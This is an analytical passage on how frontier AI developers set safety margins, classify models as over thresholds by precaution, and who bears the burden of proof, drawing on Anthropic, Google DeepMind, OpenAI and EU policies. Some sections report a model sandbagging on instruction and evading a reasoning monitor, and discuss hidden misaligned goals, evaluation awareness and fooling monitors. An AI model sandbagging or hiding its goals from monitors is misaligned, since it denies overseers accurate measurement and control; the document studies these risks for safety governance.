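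If a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of *D*, the alarm goes off at *D*/6. A model just below that point could increase its effective compute fourfold before the next test and reach two-thirds of *D*. That leaves a margin of a factor of 1.5, so training could continue while the testers worked. The margin leaves little room for weak elicitation, though, because overlooking just one of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed could use it up several times over.

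If a model reached the test's warning threshold before the next level of security was ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and find out how dangerous the model was. If the tests proved too cautious, the company could write new ones, but it had to update its policy before resuming training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would tightly restrict access to the weights and consider deleting them.

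Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. In a review of its first year under the policy, it reported that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

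The new rule required a model to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, and Anthropic kept this wording in version 2.2, from May 2025. Staff informally forecast how much the test results would improve before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. If it was just below, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

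At the growth rate given in a footnote to version 2.2, the old sixfold buffer would have lasted about six months. Anthropic estimated there that effective compute at the frontier grew by a factor of about 35 a year between 2018 and 2024. It reached that figure by multiplying 4.2 for additional computing power by 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training.

The assessment schedule had also become looser. Under the 2024 rules, a model could gain almost a factor of four from training, plus six months of better techniques, before Anthropic had to run a full assessment. If techniques contribute a factor of three a year, six months of them contribute about 1.7, and the combined gain is nearly a factor of seven. Anthropic therefore needed a larger buffer than under the old schedule, but it no longer specified one.

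Anthropic sets no buffer in version 3.4 of its framework either, and the word "buffer" appears only in the history of changes. The company says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises a separate analysis between its regular Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. It also suggests that it may need earlier, more easily measured thresholds before the one for automated research, with lighter safeguards, but it hasn't set any.

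### Google DeepMind's alerts and lower levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had a similar schedule. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised "an adequate safety buffer" without giving a size, but the buffer would have had to cover at least the sixfold increase in effective compute allowed between tests.

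Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, then uses lighter checks to decide whether later versions need another full assessment. Version 3.1 of its framework sets no compute interval between assessments. The alert thresholds are set "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. If models improve too fast for this buffer, the company may test more often or adjust the alerts.

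If a model sets off an alert but Google DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the company can also update the threshold to make the alert less sensitive. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed something similar, but Anthropic had to revise the published policy first. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't state the scores that trigger alerts, so nobody could tell from the framework alone that a threshold had changed.

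*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes alerts from the Tracked Capability Levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026. An alert is a sign that a model may be approaching a critical level, while a tracked level is a separate threshold for less serious harm.

There are two tracked levels so far. One covers models that could help people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm. The other covers models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, that the company can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. A model at either level needs a risk assessment and safeguards proportionate to the danger, but not a safety case.

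These levels make the company act earlier, but it's hard to say how much earlier. The GovAI reviewer points out that the framework doesn't explain the difference between significant and severe harm, or which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level. A model might move from the lower weapons level to the higher one in a month or in two years. Since Google DeepMind defines alert thresholds only for its critical levels, it has no stated margin below its tracked levels.

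### What the EU Code says about margins

The EU Code lists what a margin has to cover. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", meaning the large-scale risk in question. It must also take into account:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model after the assessment
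- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or the past inaccuracy of similar assessments
- doubts about the safeguards, which attackers might get round or switch off

The first two items cover the same points as the three parts of the invented example. The third item matters once a developer relies on safeguards, because a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in a test may block fewer after attackers have spent a month studying it.

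The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, but a signatory must describe it to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The signatory must also explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. In its framework, it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

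A signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it has to act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model. It therefore has to consider future progress even if today's model is well within the limits.

Companies still choose how much risk they will accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies can't adjust their tolerance just before a release because they have to set their criteria in advance. This seems slightly too strong. The Code lets companies update their frameworks, so a company could still loosen its criteria, but it would have to record how and why.

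The Code's reference to past accuracy could also give behaviour tests a margin. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues were mostly within a factor of five of the real rate, so a developer willing to accept one failure in 100,000 replies could require a forecast below one in 500,000. That margin would have been too small for calculator hacking, where their forecast was furthest off.

### What engineers have and AI developers lack

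Engineers have long used margins like these. If a beam has to carry 10 tonnes and the safety factor is 1.5, the engineer designs it to hold 15. Designers of airliner structures commonly use the same factor. Anthropic's factor of six is much larger, but at the growth rate the company later estimated, it covered only about half a year of progress.

A safety factor of 1.5 can be enough because engineers know so much about what they are building. They can weigh the load, break sample beams to measure their strength, and study past collapses. They also measure load and strength in the same unit, so "1.5 times as strong as the load requires" has a clear meaning.

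AI developers have little of this for catastrophic risks. The 80 is the least certain number in the invented example, because nobody has watched models of increasing ability until one caused a catastrophe. Points on a biology test and deaths in an attack also have no common unit. And unlike the load on a beam, an attacker will look for the weakest point in a set of safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in 2023, when it compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". It had loosely modelled its safety levels on those that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The highest laboratory levels are for pathogens that already exist, but Anthropic's higher levels were for AI systems that nobody had built.

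### When every new model sets off the alarm

A margin is useful only while some models score below the alert. Suppose the next three models in the example score 88, 93 and 95. All three are above both the alert at 57 and the score of 80 that was assumed to mark danger. They may all be dangerous, or the test may measure something easier than causing harm, such as recalling textbook knowledge. Either way, the developer can no longer tell from the test how close each model is to causing harm. Near the top of the scale, even a large improvement in ability may add only a point or two.

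Astra scored about 25 points above the threshold on OpenAI's virology test, even before any adjustment for refusals, but that margin doesn't show how much closer Astra would bring a beginner to making a weapon.

Another way to build a margin is to test for an easier ability that should appear first, but this too stops working once models have that ability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic could rule this out by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do those tasks, Anthropic would have to test for the full threshold. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like".

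When the alarm goes off for every model, a developer can build a harder test, treat the models as over the threshold, or raise the score that triggers the alarm. Raising the score is the easiest option and the riskiest. Moving it from 57 to 66 would cut the margin from 23 points to 14, which is less than the 19 points the developer expects better elicitation and progress alone to add. That change would need a good reason, such as evidence that the danger starts at 90 rather than 80. The fact that earlier models set off the alarm without being dangerous is a poor reason, because the alarm is supposed to go off before a model is dangerous.

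### Jumps larger than the margin

The example assumes that models improve steadily, by 1.5 points a month. Real improvements can be much more sudden. On OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, Astra scored 41 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have tested versions in between, which would have given it some warning. Elicitation can produce jumps too. Better tools alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score by 66 points, so a 10-point allowance for the elicitation gap would have been far too small.

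Sudden jumps are especially likely on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task 11% of the time. If it improves to 95% per step, it will finish 60% of the time. A developer that measured only finished tasks would see a jump of 49 points, which it could have predicted if it had also measured the 15-point rise in accuracy per step.

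Models that speed up AI research would also shorten the warning that a margin gives, even if the margin itself stayed the same. In 2025, Anthropic defined its higher threshold for automated research as two years of normal progress in one, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute per year. At that speed, a sixfold buffer would last about three months instead of six.

Developers can reduce the danger by testing in smaller steps. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests during training for this reason, and suggested that higher levels of risk might call for a test at every doubling of effective compute. Smaller steps help with jumps in capability that come from training, but not with those that come from someone finding a better way to use a model that has already been released.

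### Guesses that others can check

A sceptic could say that a margin only makes a guess look like a measurement, because every number behind the alert at 57 is an estimate. If the danger could start anywhere from 70 to 90, the elicitation gap could be 5 to 30 points and progress could be 5 to 15, then the right alert could be anywhere from 21 to 76. Anthropic's experience supports the sceptic, since the company set a figure for its buffer and later admitted that it couldn't predict buffers with confidence.

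Even if a margin is a guess, other people can check it once it's written down. If the developer predicts 9 points of progress and the next round shows 15, the margin was too small and the alert should have been at 51. After several rounds, the developer will know how wrong its forecasts tend to be, and the EU Code tells companies to take that kind of record into account. The developer can check the measurement error by repeating the test with new questions. If outside testers get 20 more points out of the model, the allowance of 10 for elicitation was too low.

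The dangerous level of capability is much harder to check. Laboratory trials use harmless substitutes, and nobody wants to wait for a successful attack to confirm the level. A developer can therefore get better at estimating how far a model's capability might exceed its test score and still be badly wrong about where the danger begins.

Even so, I think a rough number is better than a phrase like "sufficiently far below".

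## Declaring a threshold crossed because it cannot be ruled out

Even with a sensible margin, a test score doesn't show exactly how capable a model is. It leaves a range of plausible levels. Let *L* be the bottom of that range, *U* the top, and *T* the capability threshold. A developer can then reach one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | What the developer usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | *U* < *T* | Keeps its existing safeguards |
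| Not ruled out | *L* < *T* ≤ *U* | Adds the stronger safeguards provisionally and keeps testing |
| Reached | *L* ≥ *T* | Adds the stronger safeguards and keeps them |

Precautionary classification means treating a threshold as reached when it has not been ruled out. A developer may be unable to rule it out because the model performed strongly or because the tests were weak. A developer that has barely tested its model is left with a very wide range of plausible capability levels and can't rule out anything, while one that has tested thoroughly may have a narrow range that still includes the threshold.

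### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made the first well-known decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections.

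According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided before it had the results to give its next frontier model the stronger protections, even if nobody had shown that they were necessary. It made this decision after releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It wanted to have the protections ready early and expected to need practice in running them.

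The test results were mixed. In the most direct test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. That seems right for such small groups, because the uplift would have been almost 2.9 times if the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%.

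Other results were mixed. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the threshold of more than 80%. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical errors. But outside experts who probed the model found substantially increased risk in parts of the process.

Anthropic also used two long virology tasks whose scores corresponded to the three verdicts. A score below 50% ruled the threshold out, a score above 80% counted towards having reached it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle range. Anthropic nevertheless judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold, based on other evidence that included a lower uplift of 1.70 times and the opinion of experts who found the model similar to Sonnet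 3.7. Both models had scores in the middle range but only Opus 4 was given stronger protections, so the verdict depended on how Anthropic weighed all the results together. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked at the time how exactly the company had reached its conclusion about Opus 4.

Calling the decision "precautionary" may make it sound more voluntary than it was. Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher level once the company couldn't show that Opus 4 was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic later gave the same reason, saying it could no longer confidently rule out uplift.

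Because of this decision, Anthropic added separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and that block a narrow class of help with biological weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, since stealing the model would require moving a very large file. Anthropic reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

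By February 2026, a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had met or crossed the thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's ASL-3 biology tests. The company therefore had months of practice before it had a model that clearly looked more dangerous on those tests. This supports the decision to start early, but doesn't settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI took a similar approach that summer. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, and did the same for its reasoning model gpt-5-thinking in August. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards for High anyway.

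Thirteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI was still treating its newest model, Astra, as High in biology on a precautionary basis, and said that laboratory studies might eventually change its assessment. A provisional classification can easily last this long because the studies that could settle it are slow and hard to interpret, and a developer that already has the safeguards in place has less reason to hurry.

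### Claude Opus 4.6 and the grey zone

A developer can judge a model to be below a threshold and still act as if it might be above it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold, which Anthropic called AI R&D-4, was for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but described the case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed the company in a "gray zone".

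The automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. It scored 0.61 on a set of research tasks where a score below 0.6 would have done so. In another test, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one, which Anthropic read as a sign that better tools could draw out considerably more ability.

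Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether improvements in tools and scaffolding over the next three months would probably make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it likely or already true, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher.

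Anthropic questioned the worrying survey answers more closely than the comforting ones, which reverses the usual asymmetry. It doesn't mention going back to the eleven people who had said no, some of whom might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds. In Anthropic's defence, a "yes" in a survey is an opinion about the model, not an existence proof like a successful attack, and inconsistent answers deserve a follow-up. But it would have been fairer to follow up with everyone.

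Anthropic acted more cautiously than its verdict required. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, it would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and an affirmative case that Anthropic had identified and reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals. Anthropic wrote that case anyway, because it had promised to do so for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It made that promise so that its compliance wouldn't depend on difficult and subjective judgements of capability.

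The result, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions at "very low but not negligible". Its argument has four main steps:

- Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Tests, monitoring and outside reviews found no evidence of such goals.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that much scrutiny.
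- Even a model that wanted to do harm would struggle to get past the safeguards, because Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to carry out complex long-term plans.

The first two steps are about behaviour, but the last two are about what the model can't do. Anthropic had avoided one uncertain judgement of capability by writing a case that depends on other uncertain judgements of capability. The behaviour evidence was also open to doubt. METR (2026) reviewed the case in March and agreed with the overall conclusion, but thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment results. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which made it think there might be more.

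In the same system card, Anthropic changed a warning level in its test for CBRN-4, the higher of its thresholds for biological and other weapons. The test asked experts with PhDs to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 as an important warning. It lowered that number to 1.8, which it considered closer to what people would need to follow the protocol in a real laboratory.

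The group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change didn't affect this verdict. But a future group that averages three failures would have triggered the old warning and won't trigger the new one. It is also hard to tell models apart with this trial. Groups averaged 8.4 failures in two days with Opus 4, 6.6 in three days with Opus 4.6, and 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5, so the extra time might explain the whole difference.

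### Astra and cybersecurity

OpenAI's decision about Astra is the only case here in which later tests confirmed the suspicion. Under the company's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

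OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical because Sol couldn't carry out such attacks on its own. Astra's early results were much stronger. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

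OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and extended monitoring to all uses in which Astra could act through tools, including training and testing. It also held back some larger training runs for future versions of the model, and restarted the main one on 28 August. The two-week pause in some training that followed the break-in at Hugging Face was separate and didn't involve Astra.

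Meanwhile, the testers built the set of newer flaws because Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have come partly from memory. In the browser test, Astra's attack could run commands on a person's computer once the person opened a malicious file. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's limited rights to full control of the machine. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

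Even this verdict needed some judgement. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and the outside testers at Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. The framework requires only one of its two conditions, and the second fits the evidence better because Astra had gone from a general goal to a working attack without guidance. OpenAI could have argued that the evidence fell short of its definition, but it took the more cautious reading.

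OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with limits. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a version that refused more requests. Automated monitors could also stop the model if it seemed to be acting without permission.

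The two announcements were 25 days apart. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, its staff would have spent most of August developing a Critical model under weaker controls. The framework requires safeguards for Critical models even during development, so the early decision mattered well before the public could use Astra.

One confirmed case doesn't show that the other precautionary decisions were right. OpenAI could settle this one in weeks by having Astra attack real software, but biology has no equivalent test, so decisions about biology have stayed provisional for much longer.

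### Two standards for biology

OpenAI applied precaution to Astra's biology results at the High level but not at the next level. Astra was above the High thresholds in three of four tests, though in one of those three only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. OpenAI treated Astra as High without proof that it could help a novice make a weapon.

The Critical level is for models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI used four tests for this level, one that it had used before and three new ones based on unpublished experiments. The table gives the better of Astra's scores where OpenAI tested both the main model and a helpful-only version:

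| What the model had to predict | Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy would package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

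Astra fell short in all four. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical but should keep the High safeguards.

There are good reasons to treat the levels differently. Helping an expert invent a new threat is much harder than helping a novice with a known one, so a model is less likely to be able to do it in the first place. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that the model has the ability, and let *d* again be the chance that the test would bring the ability out. If models without the ability always fail, the chance that the model has it despite failing is:

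*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose a test has a 50% chance of revealing the ability if the model has it. If testers initially think there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, a negative result lowers that to 33%. If they start at 5%, the same result lowers it to 2.6%. A mediocre test can therefore be enough to dismiss an unlikely danger, although whether 2.6% is low enough depends on how bad the danger is.

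The tests may also be easier than the real task. In the human protein test, OpenAI gave the model about half of the measurements and asked it to predict the rest. A model that does this poorly is probably not ready to design something new and dangerous. Astra scored about the same as Sol on two of the tests (0.528 against 0.529 on virus shells, and 0.45 against 0.43 on coronaviruses), whereas it was far ahead in cybersecurity.

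But OpenAI calls its Critical thresholds preliminary. It said the thresholds for the three new tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. If OpenAI lowered the virus-shell threshold from 0.600 to 0.525, Astra would be over it. Preliminary tests were enough for OpenAI to say in August that it could not rule out Critical for cybersecurity, which makes sense if developers should act early on signs of danger. It is harder to see why preliminary tests should also be enough to rule out the most dangerous level in biology.

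The four tests also cover only part of the problem. They mostly measure prediction that could help with biological design, while OpenAI's list of things that could hold an expert back includes creative ideas, laboratory work, practical operations and automation. None of the tests measures how much an expert achieves with Astra's help. An expert might use specialised software for the predictions Astra makes poorly, and use Astra for other tasks.

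Other evidence in OpenAI's system card is less reassuring than the four scores. SecureBio asked Astra's helpful-only version to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. It reached 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Two versions of Astra were also the first models SecureBio had tested that could generate designable proteins within the limits of the task. These results are signs of progress in skills closer to an expert's work, though they don't show that Astra is Critical. In explaining why it cleared the model, OpenAI mentions only its own four tests.

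A low score can also have causes other than low ability. On the retired protein test in which one candidate out of five worked, Astra scored 0%. If naming the right protein earned full credit, picking one at random each time would have scored about 20%. Astra didn't know how many candidates worked, which may explain part of the gap, but a score below chance is very weak evidence of how much biology a model knows.

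A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught less than 11% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

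If Astra had held back by the same proportion on the virus-shell test, its true score would have been about 0.65, above the threshold. With the same adjustment, its scores for the human protein and the coronaviruses would still be below their thresholds. This is only an illustration, since the tests use different scales and OpenAI had to instruct Astra to sandbag. But it shows why a near miss is much weaker evidence than a score far below the threshold.

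OpenAI is probably right that Astra isn't Critical in biology, because all four results were below the line and two of them showed little or no improvement over Sol. But the evidence fits "not ruled out, but unlikely" better than "ruled out". Such a verdict could require trials with experts and a date for deciding again, without requiring every safeguard for Critical. OpenAI is already doing some preparation of this kind by developing four scenarios of how an expert might misuse a future model. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 specialists to work out what to test and which safeguards to consider.

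### The same pattern in other models

OpenAI followed the same pattern when it earlier classified GPT-5.6 Sol. As a precaution, it treated Sol as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It then relied on Sol's failure to complete attacks in tests to conclude that the model was below Critical, the higher level, in cybersecurity.

*Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on judging overall risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded overall that the model did not advance beyond the most capable one Anthropic already had. This comparison is a sensible shortcut if the company judged the stronger model correctly, but if it didn't, it will repeat the mistake with every weaker model it clears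 this way.

In July, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research and was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. This verdict is much firmer than February's, which placed an earlier model in a grey zone, but it applies to a higher threshold. The February threshold was about replacing an entry-level researcher. A model can be close to that level and still be far from substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, so the July verdict doesn't mean that Anthropic has become better at ruling out the earlier threshold.

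## Who has to make the case, and how strong it must be

When tests don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, whether the developer can release it depends on who carries the burden of proof. The developer can release the model if evaluators must show that it is dangerous, but has to wait if the developer must show that it is safe.

Suppose one regulator blocks a model only if the probability that it is dangerous, given all the evidence, is above 90%, and another allows a model only if that probability is below 1%. If the probability is 20%, the first regulator allows the model and the second blocks it. The burden of proof determines whether the rule sets a condition for blocking a model or for allowing it, and the standard of proof determines the threshold.

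Some early supporters of dangerous-capability testing thought a company should be free to release a model as long as independent evaluators found nothing wrong with it. Critics replied that the company should have to show that the model is safe. A catastrophe could be permanent, while wrongly delaying a model only postpones its benefits. Evaluators may also miss a danger, especially one that the model hides, and they have less money, staff and knowledge of the model than the company that built it. Drug companies already carry this burden, since they have to run trials and wait for a regulator to review the results before they can sell a drug.

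### The argument from inability

A developer that carries the burden needs a safety case. The simplest kind argues that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it, or the person using it, tried. The argument has five steps:

| Step | Evidence it needs | What goes wrong as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| The harm can only come about in certain ways | A list of those ways, which outside experts have checked | A more capable model may find a way that isn't on the list |
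| Each way requires an ability that testers can measure | Reasons to think that an attack would fail without it | The model may make up for the missing ability with another |
| The test is no harder than the real task | A comparison of the two | Models pass the easy tests, and harder ones are slow to build |
| The model failed the test | A record of how hard the testers tried | The model may fail on purpose |
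| It will still lack the ability at the next assessment | A forecast and a safety margin | Faster progress uses up the margin sooner |

The argument works only if all five steps hold. If a developer is 95% sure of each and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five hold is about 77%. The model could still be safe if a step fails, so this doesn't mean it is 23% likely to be dangerous. But 77% is far too low to rely on this argument alone when the harm would be catastrophic.

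The argument has the great advantage of working whatever the model's goals are. A model that can't build a weapon is no danger in that respect, however badly it behaves. But the argument fails once the model starts passing the tests. When Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite, it said that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Nor were those results strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

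### What has to replace it

Once a developer can no longer rule out sabotage by showing that a model is incapable of it, evidence about the model's propensities can partly make up for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also suggests dividing up the developer's systems so that no model has access to too much, reviewing the code that models write, and monitoring what they do.

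The August Risk Report makes an argument of this kind, with eight main claims. The first, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is still about inability. Most of the others concern how the models behave and whether safeguards would stop them. Another claim is that the company's list of threats is good enough. The argument from inability also starts with that claim, and it is no easier to establish here.

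When there are several safeguards, one can fail without causing a disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals that the behaviour tests missed, and a 10% chance that monitoring would fail to stop a dangerous model. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is 1%. But a model that can fool the behaviour tests is probably better than most at fooling the monitors. If monitoring has a 50% chance of failing to stop such a model, the chance of both failures rises to 5%.

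The same problem affects one of the report's central claims, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad goals, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It says each of these makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion only if they don't share a weakness. If models can hide their goals from alignment tests, for example, the earlier models may have done so too.

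Anthropic's policy notes that by the time AI can automate research, it may also be doing much of the analysis behind the safety case. The policy therefore recommends setting very high standards of evidence at that level and checking carefully whether AI systems have manipulated any of the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it can't do much to settle whether Claude is trustworthy.

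### From a requirement to a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. At the AI R&D-4 threshold, it also required an affirmative case about misaligned goals, like the one Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

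Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the new version recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at a new, higher threshold for automated research. Anthropic doesn't promise to make one itself if others won't. Version 3.0 also dropped the language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable.

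Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions, and the company had already weakened it. In 2023, it could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version of the policy, it could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic also originally promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but later removed that promise.

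Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also changed the default. Before, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead, so it needs a reason to strengthen safeguards rather than to weaken them.

In return, Anthropic publishes more. In each Risk Report, it must state whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. The report also covers unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the world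 dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Anthropic must still explain its reasoning, but its policy no longer specifies what happens if that reasoning is weak.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed one, it could add safeguards as a precaution, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same.

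Anthropic also concluded that one company alone couldn't meet the requirements planned for higher levels. The research organisation RAND had said that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Governments had moved slowly on safety. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

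Another reason was that the old policy gave the people assessing the models an incentive to find that a model hadn't crossed a higher threshold. Declaring one crossed could have forced Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report this reason, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, set it out separately.

The incentive was real, but having someone else make the judgement could address it without removing the consequences. In version 3.4, Anthropic similarly says that the best arrangement is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

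Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but warmed to it. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own promises without publishing more. They also say that Anthropic largely assesses itself, and that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

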